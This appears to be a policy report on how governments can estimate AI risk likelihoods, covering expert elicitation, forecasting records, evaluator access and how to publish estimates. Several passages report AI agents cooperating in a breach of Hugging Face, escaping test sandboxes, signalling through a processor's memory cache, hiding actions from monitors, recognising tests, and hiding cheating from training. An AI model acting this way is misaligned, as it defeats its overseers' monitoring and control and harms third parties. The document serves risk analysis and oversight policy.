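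Reports of near-misses in aviation are useful because a near-miss and a crash often have the same causes up to the last moment, when luck or a final safeguard makes the difference. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions for landing near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for pilots to report near-misses.

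The events before the Hugging Face breach fit this pattern well. In May and June, agents had already used Artifactory as a message board, broken into it and reached the internet. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Anyone who treated the 27 June alarm as a near-miss would have had good reason to stop the tests then, 11 days before the agents got out again.

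It is much less clear what worse incident the breach was a near-miss for. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The case for this view is that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack they knew was wrong, and that their developer found out only after the victim announced it. If those agents had had a more destructive goal, they would already have had administrator-level access to a company that many others depend on.

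The damage from the breach was limited mainly because the agents were looking for clues about a scoring program and stopped when they found none, not because a final safeguard prevented something worse. To convert the breach into a probability of catastrophe, analysts would need to know how often agents will pursue goals that require great damage, and whether they could resist a determined effort to shut them down. The breach provides very little evidence about either. Near-misses in aviation are a better guide to crashes, because pilots do not decide how close to fly to a mountain according to what they hope to gain.

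Near-misses can still show how quickly people respond, which tests of models cannot. The invented chain for loss of control used a 5% chance that staff would fail to stop an agent in time. The agents at Hugging Face took about 13 hours to get from their first foothold to administrator-level access. OpenAI stopped the September escape after about two and a half hours, but took 12 days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack and 54 days to find the Medicare access. If 13 hours is the limit, OpenAI was too slow in two of the three cases, which is consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The sample is also biased towards failure, because an escape that staff stop within minutes rarely becomes a public incident. Developers would have to log those quick stops too before anyone could replace the assumed 5% with a measured rate.

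## How far can expert judgement fill the gaps?

Until developers keep such logs, any figure for how often staff fail to stop an agent in time is a guess. Data may never exist for other figures, such as how many groups will attempt a biological attack next year. Governments can ask experts to estimate these figures. Structured elicitation is a family of methods for doing this while limiting the common faults of group opinion, such as vague answers, overconfidence and deference to the most senior person.

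### How structured elicitation works

The organisers first write questions whose answers can later be checked. For example, they might ask "What is the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028?" rather than "Is AI-enabled bioterrorism likely?", which is too vague. Experts answer separately so that they can't copy each other, and they give a range or a spread of probabilities as well as a best guess. They then read each other's answers and reasons, discuss or comment on them, and revise their own answers. Finally, the organisers combine the answers.

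The Delphi method collects expert judgement in several anonymous rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds between September and November 2025, starting with 272 experts from 37 countries. For the risks in their own field, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. In the later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers, with the reasons but no names, and could change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed to the end.

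For rare events, how organisers combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. If five experts put a risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the average is 2.3%. Most of that average comes from the highest estimate, but raising that estimate to 90% would not change the median.

Some organisers give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. In the best-known scheme, by the mathematician Roger Cooke, only the organisers know the answers. Suppose each expert answers 20 questions with ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. About 18 of the ranges should then contain it. An expert with only 10 that do is almost certainly overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among experts who pass, those with narrower ranges get more weight.

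With AI, it is hard to find test questions close enough to the real ones. An expert might know how long ransomware gangs usually stay inside a network but not how long an AI agent could evade its operator. The Delphi panel took no such test, and its organisers warn that its members are specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accuracy.

That panel's average estimate was a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. For misaligned AI, the category closest to loss of control, the figure was about 17%. With sensible, affordable precautions, the estimates fell to 12% and 9%. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, so the panel's 21% is at least 60 times as high.

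Much of the gap may come from definitions. One tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people, while the Delphi panel's threshold was a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as equal values each life at $100,000, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach. The choice of experts probably matters too. Of the 826 people the team can confirm received an invitation, only 163 completed the survey, and others volunteered. People who worry about AI are presumably more willing to answer three rounds of questions about it.

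### Estimates that depend on what AI can do

A government that tests models would find conditional estimates more useful, because it could look up the estimate that matches its test results. The best example is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting tournament records, to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change their estimates.

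| Assumption | Median expert's chance for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists in a test on troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk, which is a useful finding even if all four figures are too high or too low. But in the second and third rows, they gave a slightly higher risk for a good score on a test than for half of all non-experts being able to make live influenza, which sounds far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts were recording a general sense of alarm more than working through the steps of an attack.

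Someone who gives the risks in the first two rows, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matches the virologists by early 2026, can't think AI has more than a 20% chance of doing so by then, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the risk on the panel's own figures was 1.5%.

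Later forecasters did not treat it that way. The Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to 77 people for its study of the laboratory trial with novices, which began after o3 had passed the test. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, although the slightly wider definition also counted epidemics that did $1 trillion of damage. This was a different group, and some of its members may have doubted that a written test is a good measure of the ability to make a virus. Still, a programme that used the first panel's answers to turn test scores into likelihoods would have reported a risk five times as high as the second panel's estimate. Neither figure is a probability of weaponisation, because the institute counts accidental laboratory leaks as human-caused.

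### Australia's survey and Britain's risk register

In August 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors published *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts in AI, policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. The experts rated how likely five threats were to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or over A$20 million in damage) in Australia within five years. They also rated how severe the harm would be. The charity reported the results in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the government.

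| Threat | Experts who thought it likely (a chance of 55% or more) | Experts who expected over 40 deaths or A$200 million of damage if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that make errors or fake results | 71% | 48% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% |
| Agents that exceed their authority | 47% | 43% |
| Easier access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% |
| Loss of control of a model by its developer | 18% | 74% |

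The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives the panel's overall estimates as 10–20% over five years for loss of control and 40–50% for access to dangerous capabilities.

The 10–20% estimate covers any loss of control that does more than moderate harm. The median expert also thought that a loss of control would be catastrophic, with over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion of damage, but nobody asked the experts how likely a catastrophe was. Multiplying the estimate by the 54% who chose "catastrophic" wouldn't give that likelihood, because the 54% is a share of experts, not a probability.

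The survey borrowed its method from Britain's National Risk Register, which The Strategist uses to argue that losing control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The comparison is shaky. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials estimate the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", such as a pandemic about as bad as planners can plausibly expect. The Australian experts estimated the chance of anything above a low threshold, which is bound to be higher.

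The periods can differ as well. Britain assesses likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two for malicious acts. If the rate stays the same, an attack with a 5% chance in two years has about a 12% chance in five. The article's claim that every AI threat posed a higher risk than terrorist attacks on public transport would therefore need a correction for this difference, which the article does not mention.

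British officials score likelihood from 1 (under 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), with bands of 0.2–1%, 1–5% and 5–25% in between. For malicious acts, they weigh attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the register's July 2026 edition put new scenarios for cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems at 5–25%, labelled "highly unlikely". The Australian estimate for loss of control falls inside that band, but The Strategist calls it "far from a remote chance". Both descriptions are defensible, so there is good reason to publish the number along with the words.

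The likelihood bands are wide enough to hide the effect of AI. If the chance of a cyberattack on a water company were 6% over two years and AI then made such attacks four times as frequent, the chance would rise to about 22%, but the score would not change.

AI loss of control has had no score of its own. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include it, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk, which is a continuing problem rather than an emergency. He added that the department that houses AISI keeps a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, but he gave no likelihoods for them (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Defence Online (2026) reports seven new risks in the July edition and names five, none of which is loss of control.

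### How accurate the forecasts have been

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Models matched the virologists about five years earlier than forecasters expected. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and was proved wrong within the year. But the 77 forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. Forecasters seem more likely to underestimate how models will score in tests than what people will achieve with the models, but two or three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

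Knowing the subject did not help with the laboratory trial.

| Group | Forecast for novices with AI | Forecast for novices without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The 30 biosecurity experts fell between the forecasters and the virologists. The groups were small and their differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of virology. The virologists may simply have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

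The same study allows a rough check on weighting by performance. The institute picked out the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the trial. Their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70, compared with 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, for the whole group. The 15 still disagreed widely about a rare event three years away, although they had agreed fairly well about a laboratory trial that would end within months.

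The forecasters' estimates moved closer together after they learned the trial's results. They had also seen each other's forecasts by then, so some of the agreement may be due to conformity.

The remaining disagreement would take too long to settle by waiting. If the true chance of an epidemic is 0.3% a year, there is a 94% chance that 20 years will pass without one, and at 1.5% a year the chance is still 74%. The higher figure would look implausible only after about two centuries without an epidemic. Forecasting tournaments avoid the wait by asking many questions that resolve within a year or so, but they can reward forecasters for treating rare events as impossible. On 100 unrelated questions that each have a 0.3% chance of a "yes", someone who answers 0% every time has a 74% chance of a perfect record, and would then beat a forecaster who had correctly said 0.3%.

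### Should these numbers guide policy?

Campaigners already use expert probabilities to argue for regulation. A University of Queensland article (2026) disputes the Australian Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific rules should be a last resort. It cites expert assessments of AI risk, which it puts at 4,000 to 30,000 times as high as the one-in-30-million risk of death per commercial flight. This comparison divides expert opinion by a rate based on counting deaths over a very large number of flights, which makes the opinion look like a measurement.

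Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject such figures for the most extreme case, human extinction by AI. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that a probability can come from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or somebody's judgement. There is no such record or theory for extinction by AI, so only judgement is left, and nobody can show that a forecaster is good at judging events of this kind.

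Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISSI who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in the 2026 Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and people could not stop them. He conceded that the probability cannot be calculated from a quantitative model or a comparable set of past events, and that any figure is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion". His own estimate was "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the probability to be lower in practice because the world will take some precautions, but he did not say how much lower.

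His reasons are more specific than his estimate. He expects AI to speed up AI research, so that systems far more capable than today's could arrive within a year or two. He argues that training rewards high scores, which teaches models to cheat, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it. He thinks the Hugging Face breach followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over. Officials can check each of these claims, but someone could accept them all and still put the risk at 5%, because the breach differed so much from a takeover attempt in those two respects.

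A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal takes the opposite view of the same breach. It points out that OpenAI had switched off its standard safeguards, set impossible tasks and built a weak barrier, and that training had rewarded undetected cheating. The essay casts doubt on talk about "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and argues that analysts should examine the routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind any figure. It also argues against using extinction as the standard, noting that one RAND study ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, although such a war could kill billions.

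Their advice to examine the routes to catastrophe is close to what a good risk model does, and it suits a government programme better than a single overall probability. Their claim that every high-profile incident involved models in training or under test is too strong. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work for a customer, though that was a far smaller event. Examining the routes still requires judgement, because there is no data for several steps on each one.

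### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

Defenders of explicit odds often reply that officials can't avoid probabilities, because deciding to spend money on a danger, like choosing a threshold for AI models, already assumes something about how likely that danger is. In his lectures, for example, Christiano declined to treat any figure as solid, but he also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in his audience. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in rich countries, so for AI to be a likelier cause, its chance of killing a given listener would have to be at least about 20%.

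The reply is right that choices limit what a person can consistently believe, but it proves less than it seems to. For example, a safeguard that would halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic is worth buying if it costs less than half that chance multiplied by $1 trillion. The last column applies this test to the middle half of the institute's 77 forecasters, whose estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, with a median of 0.3%.

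| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Worth buying if the yearly chance is above | Who would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.002% | Everyone in the middle half |
| $1 billion | 0.2% | The median forecaster, but not the most sceptical |
| $50 billion | 10% | Nobody in the middle half |

A government may refuse the $1 billion safeguard because it thinks the chance of an incident is below 0.2%, or that the safeguard would work less well or the damage would be smaller than assumed. Even if it agrees with every other assumption, its refusal shows only that its estimate is below 0.2%, which could mean 0.1% or one in a billion.

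The table also shows that expert judgement is good enough to decide on the cheapest and the most expensive safeguards. Forecasters whose estimates differ by a factor of 200 would still make the same choice about each, so more precise estimates would change nothing. For the middle safeguard, the choice depends on which forecaster the government believes, and the forecasters have answered too few questions with known answers to show whose estimates are more reliable.

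Officials can also choose without probabilities, for instance by taking the option whose worst result is least bad, as Brown and Cox recommended against an attacker whose knowledge is uncertain. But they first have to decide which bad results to consider, because somebody can always imagine a worse one. When the Cabinet Office writes a worst-case scenario for the register, it first discounts "highly unlikely variations", which means judging probability before anyone scores the scenario.

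## What access, independence and disclosure would make the estimates believable?

Most of the evidence about a frontier AI system belongs to the company that built it, whereas officials who estimate the chance of a pandemic can draw on public health records. A government's estimate can therefore be only as good as its access to that evidence. Because many of the inputs are judgements, readers also need to know who made them and who could have pressured those people.

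### What testers need from developers

| Estimate | What the developer would have to provide |
|---|---|
| What the system could do | A version without safeguards, a large allowance of tokens, and time |
| How often it breaks rules unasked | The version that customers or staff use, with its chain of thought |
| The chance of a very rare answer | The weights |
| How it will behave after release | Recent conversations and agent sessions to replay |
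| How long its safeguards hold | The version on sale, with account checks and monitoring switched on |
| How often incidents happen | Incident logs, and the number of runs by task, tools and safeguards |
| How fast staff respond | Records of every alarm, including those that staff dealt with in minutes |

A model's weights are the most useful single thing for testers to have. With them, testers can remove safeguards, estimate how often rare answers occur and suppress the model's recognition of tests. But a programme with only the weights would still have to guess how many runs customers make and how quickly staff react, which are the first and last steps of the loss-of-control chain.

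Access to the chain of thought may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the newest models.

The time needed for testing is easy to underestimate. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, described three tiers of testing. Automated tests took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work took another one to two weeks, and full attacks by experts or trials with human participants took several weeks. A 30-day review that went through the tiers in order would leave two to 16 days for the last one. Better software has probably shortened the early tiers since then, but an eight-week laboratory trial would still not fit in 30 days.

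### What S. 2938 could demand

Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Secretary of Energy could require a developer to hand over a system's code, training data and weights, along with details of its design and training. The bill gives these as examples of the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program", so the Secretary could ask for more. The examples don't include logs and counts of runs, which are needed to calculate a rate. These probably fall under the general wording, but a developer could dispute that, so naming them would be a small and valuable amendment.

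Under the bill, a developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, with no maximum. The European Union caps its penalty at €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

The bill is weaker on timing. A developer that had handed over everything the Secretary asked for could argue that it was free to release its system the same day, before anyone had tested it. The bill also doesn't make release depend on the test results.

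Giving evaluators a copy of a model's weights creates a security risk, because the weights could then be stolen from them as well as from the developer. The Energy Department's laboratories have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets, which is a good argument for putting the programme there. Testers could also work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave.

### What voluntary programmes obtain

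Developers have given AISI pre-release access to models with their cyber filters switched off, which is the access a capability test most needs. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that in April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

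Two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to examine its protections, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Testing the model alone would not have revealed the flaw, and an analyst who didn't know about it would have underestimated how often agents escape notice. OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

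In that review, the two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the groups could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding a flaw until it is fixed, but evaluators need to be free to say that something is missing and whether it would change their conclusion.

Voluntary access can also stop without notice. Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which AISI's director explained that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. AISI had no power to require access, and the British government's October plans would not change that. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, says in ITPro's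 *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contain "no obligation on AI developers".

California has chosen a middle course, in which developers disclose their evidence and the government checks it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the state's law, supports this approach but warns that California needs a stronger body of evaluators. Checking can take much less work than testing. If a developer had wrongly labelled 5% of its transcripts as harmless, an auditor who read 60 randomly chosen transcripts would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. The auditor, not the developer, would have to choose the sample.

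### Use inside the company before release

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI, and the one that escaped on 20 September was still in training. A review shortly before release would have come too late for either incident. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

Suppose a developer runs a system 10 million times during training and internal use, behind weak barriers, and one run in 2 million causes an incident. After release, customers run it 500 million times behind better barriers, and one run in 500 million causes an incident. The system causes five incidents before release and one afterwards. A programme that estimated only the risk from release would miss five-sixths of the total.

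S. 2938 applies to some of this activity. A developer has a duty to participate once it takes steps to start a training run, so the daily fine could apply to a company that had released nothing. But the bill covers a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, and a developer could argue that a half-trained model doesn't yet qualify. The ban on release would not affect a model that a company kept for its own use.

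Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without internet access, using stored copies of web pages. This reduces one part of the danger, but agents that OpenAI had told to attack the new arrangement still found ways out of their virtual machines and a way to signal to each other through a processor's memory cache. OpenAI says it has dealt with both problems. An evaluation programme would need to test such barriers as well as the models they contain.

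### Who can influence the result

Independence matters more for a likelihood than for a success rate. An official who disliked AISI's Zero Energy result, 11 successes in 11 runs, could not easily change it. But five analysts with the same 10,000 clean runs could put the chance of an incident in a day anywhere from 0.01% to 99%, depending on what they believed beforehand, so an official who wanted a lower figure could get one by choosing a different analyst.

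The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, no outsider could notice. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before officials decide. These centres don't rely on developers for money and already have secure buildings. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the industry than of the government.

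Combining the two roles is not unusual. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both writes and applies safety rules. But it also published the *Reactor Safety Study* and let Lewis's group criticise it in public, which the NSA cannot do with a classified benchmark.

CAISSI raises a different concern, about political interference. ABC News cites two unnamed former officials who say the centre's staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or bury findings to please the technology industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The evidence so far is mixed. The White House has already stopped the centre's public reports. But according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, some officials took the halt as a sign that the national cyber director, Sean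 Cairncross, and his allies wanted more say over testing. Cairncross had pushed for evaluations to give more weight to security, which does not suggest an effort to please developers.

There are serious arguments for executive direction, but none of them requires the White House to control the estimate itself. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, several agencies have to act within days, and a small office in the Commerce Department cannot give them orders. Voters can also hold a president responsible for a bad decision. The testers could send their estimate to the president and Congress at the same time, and the president could then decide what to do about it.

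In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American authorities had reviewed them, according to a Politico report cited in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story, adds that a British official confirmed the report. The stated reason was to secure American systems first, which is reasonable because anyone who tests a strong hacking model early may learn about flaws that nobody has repaired.

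AISI was testing frontier models again by 12 October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. But the order of testing can still matter, because British testers get no time before release if American officials use all 30 days of a review and the developer releases the model on the 31st.

A more familiar conflict of interest arises when a company pays its own evaluator. Anthropic has chosen the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they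 assess. A government programme avoids that problem if developers don't fund it.

### How much to keep secret

Secrecy protects informants, prevents the spread of attacks that work against safeguards, and makes tests harder for developers to train for. These are good reasons to hide the test questions and the intelligence, but weaker reasons to hide the estimate, the method and the range of uncertainty. American road-safety officials publish crash-test results, which let buyers compare cars without repeating the tests.

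Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The error in the Department of Homeland Security's formula for repeated attacks came to light after the department let an outside committee examine its method. S. 2938 similarly provides for classified assessments by independent third parties, but only "to the extent feasible". Under the bill, developers would also receive a formal report on their own systems and Congress would receive an annual plan, but neither document need be published.

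### When the test itself is dangerous

AISI's July incident had three causes that any programme could repeat. The institute had opened the internet connection, switched off the developers' cyber filters, and installed no monitoring designed for the evaluation. General security monitoring detected the activity only after agents had been acting against real people for days. AISI admitted that it had accepted this trade-off for earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. A senior official at the NCSC said that detection after the fact would not be enough.

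AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before resuming them. It would allow internet access only where staff could justify it, and with finer controls. It would monitor evaluations in real time and be able to block a model's actions. It would also design each test on the assumption that a model might overstep, and check that the task could be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the changes were in place and that the institute could resume most of its evaluations. AISI described this as a first phase of work.

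CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them in August with a new classifier. When a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI has said it will review outside testers' requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a run, according to CyberScoop.

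These protections are worth having, because at July's rate, 3,000 runs in the same conditions would include about 250 with unsanctioned actions on the live internet. But the protections also change what a test can measure. Suppose agents try to escape in 20 of 100 runs and the classifier stops them all. The testers learn that the rate of attempts is about 20%, but not how many attempts would have succeeded. Recording the 20 as failures would put the success rate at zero. Testers should record them as interrupted and measure success separately on a simulated network.

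### How to publish an estimate

A believable estimate needs the five parts of any well-formed probability and enough extra information for an outsider to challenge it. The entries in this example are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and severity | The agent deletes or exposes a customer's data unasked, at a cost of over $100,000 |
| System | A named coding agent, with its version, tools and safeguards |
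| Exposure | 50 million runs |
| Period | January to June 2027 |
| Conditions | Ordinary business use, with no deliberate attacker |
| Estimate | 0.4 incidents per million runs, or 20 in all |
| 90% interval | 0.1 to 1.6 per million, or 5 to 80 in all |
| Main assumptions | Customers' tasks resemble the replayed ones; monitoring works as well as in tests |
| Lapses | 30 June 2027, or at any change to the model, tools or safeguards |
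| Second team's result | 1.2 per million (0.3 to 4.8) |

An estimate's expiry date should depend on what could make it wrong. A weaponisation estimate might become wrong when an open-weight model of similar ability is released, which for cyber tasks has recently taken four to seven months. An estimate of ordinary mistakes could last until the next update.

A second team adds little if it shares the first team's testing setup. A fault in one of Irregular's scenarios affected several of the firm's customers, so two teams using that scenario could have agreed on the same wrong answer. The teams should build their tests separately and exchange results only when both have finished. They can still follow common standards. The international network of testing bodies completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions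 in AI measurement* (2026). If the teams disagree, as in the example, the programme should publish both figures instead of an average.

Testers also need to be able to withdraw a result. According to a column in SC Media, every evaluation should leave a record of the version tested, the configuration and who approved it. If a test environment later turns out to have been faulty, testers can use the record to find the estimates that relied on it.

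### When a number decides approval

A developer that needs a low figure to sell its product has a reason to train for the test. It could also pass without cheating, by submitting several versions of a model. Suppose a programme approves any model that gets through 100 runs without an incident. A model with an incident rate of 2% per run has about a 13% chance of passing. If the developer trains ten versions with this rate and can submit them all, the chance that at least one passes is about 76%, even though that version is no safer than the rest.

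AISI tells developers which weaknesses it has found, and they fix them, which makes the systems safer. But a model that has learned to behave well in one tested situation may behave as badly as before in a similar one, so the programme would need new scenarios after each round of feedback to find out whether the model had improved in general. For a related reason, AISI already separates the tasks it uses to draw out a model's abilities from those it uses to score them.

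S. 2938 would not tie approval to a numerical threshold at first, which should weaken these incentives. But the Secretary's plan must recommend certification and licensing, so developers would expect thresholds later. In 2024 AISI judged that the science was not mature enough for testers to certify a system as safe. It also wanted evaluators to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold.

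The invented agent could pass or fail a limit of one incident per million runs, depending on which figure is used. The first team's best estimate, 0.4, is below the limit, but the second team's, 1.2, is above it, as are the upper ends of both intervals, 1.6 and 4.8. The programme therefore has to specify which figure counts and what happens when two teams disagree. Using the upper end is more cautious, and it gives developers a reason to pay for more testing, because extra runs usually narrow the interval. The programme would also have to set either the number of runs or a stopping rule beforehand, and limit how many versions a developer can submit.

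Crossing the threshold should have a stated consequence, such as stronger safeguards, a smaller release or a delay. Programmes also need a rule for missing evidence. Counting it as a pass would reward developers for withholding their logs, while counting it as a fail could keep a harmless system off the market because of a poor test. One compromise is to assume the highest rate that the evidence allows and let the developer decide whether to wait for a better test. This could be severe. In AISI's November test, GPT-6 Astra's output described its surroundings as fabricated in 89% of runs, and the results were consistent with any attack rate up to 100% in the rest. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to wait for a test that the model treated as real.
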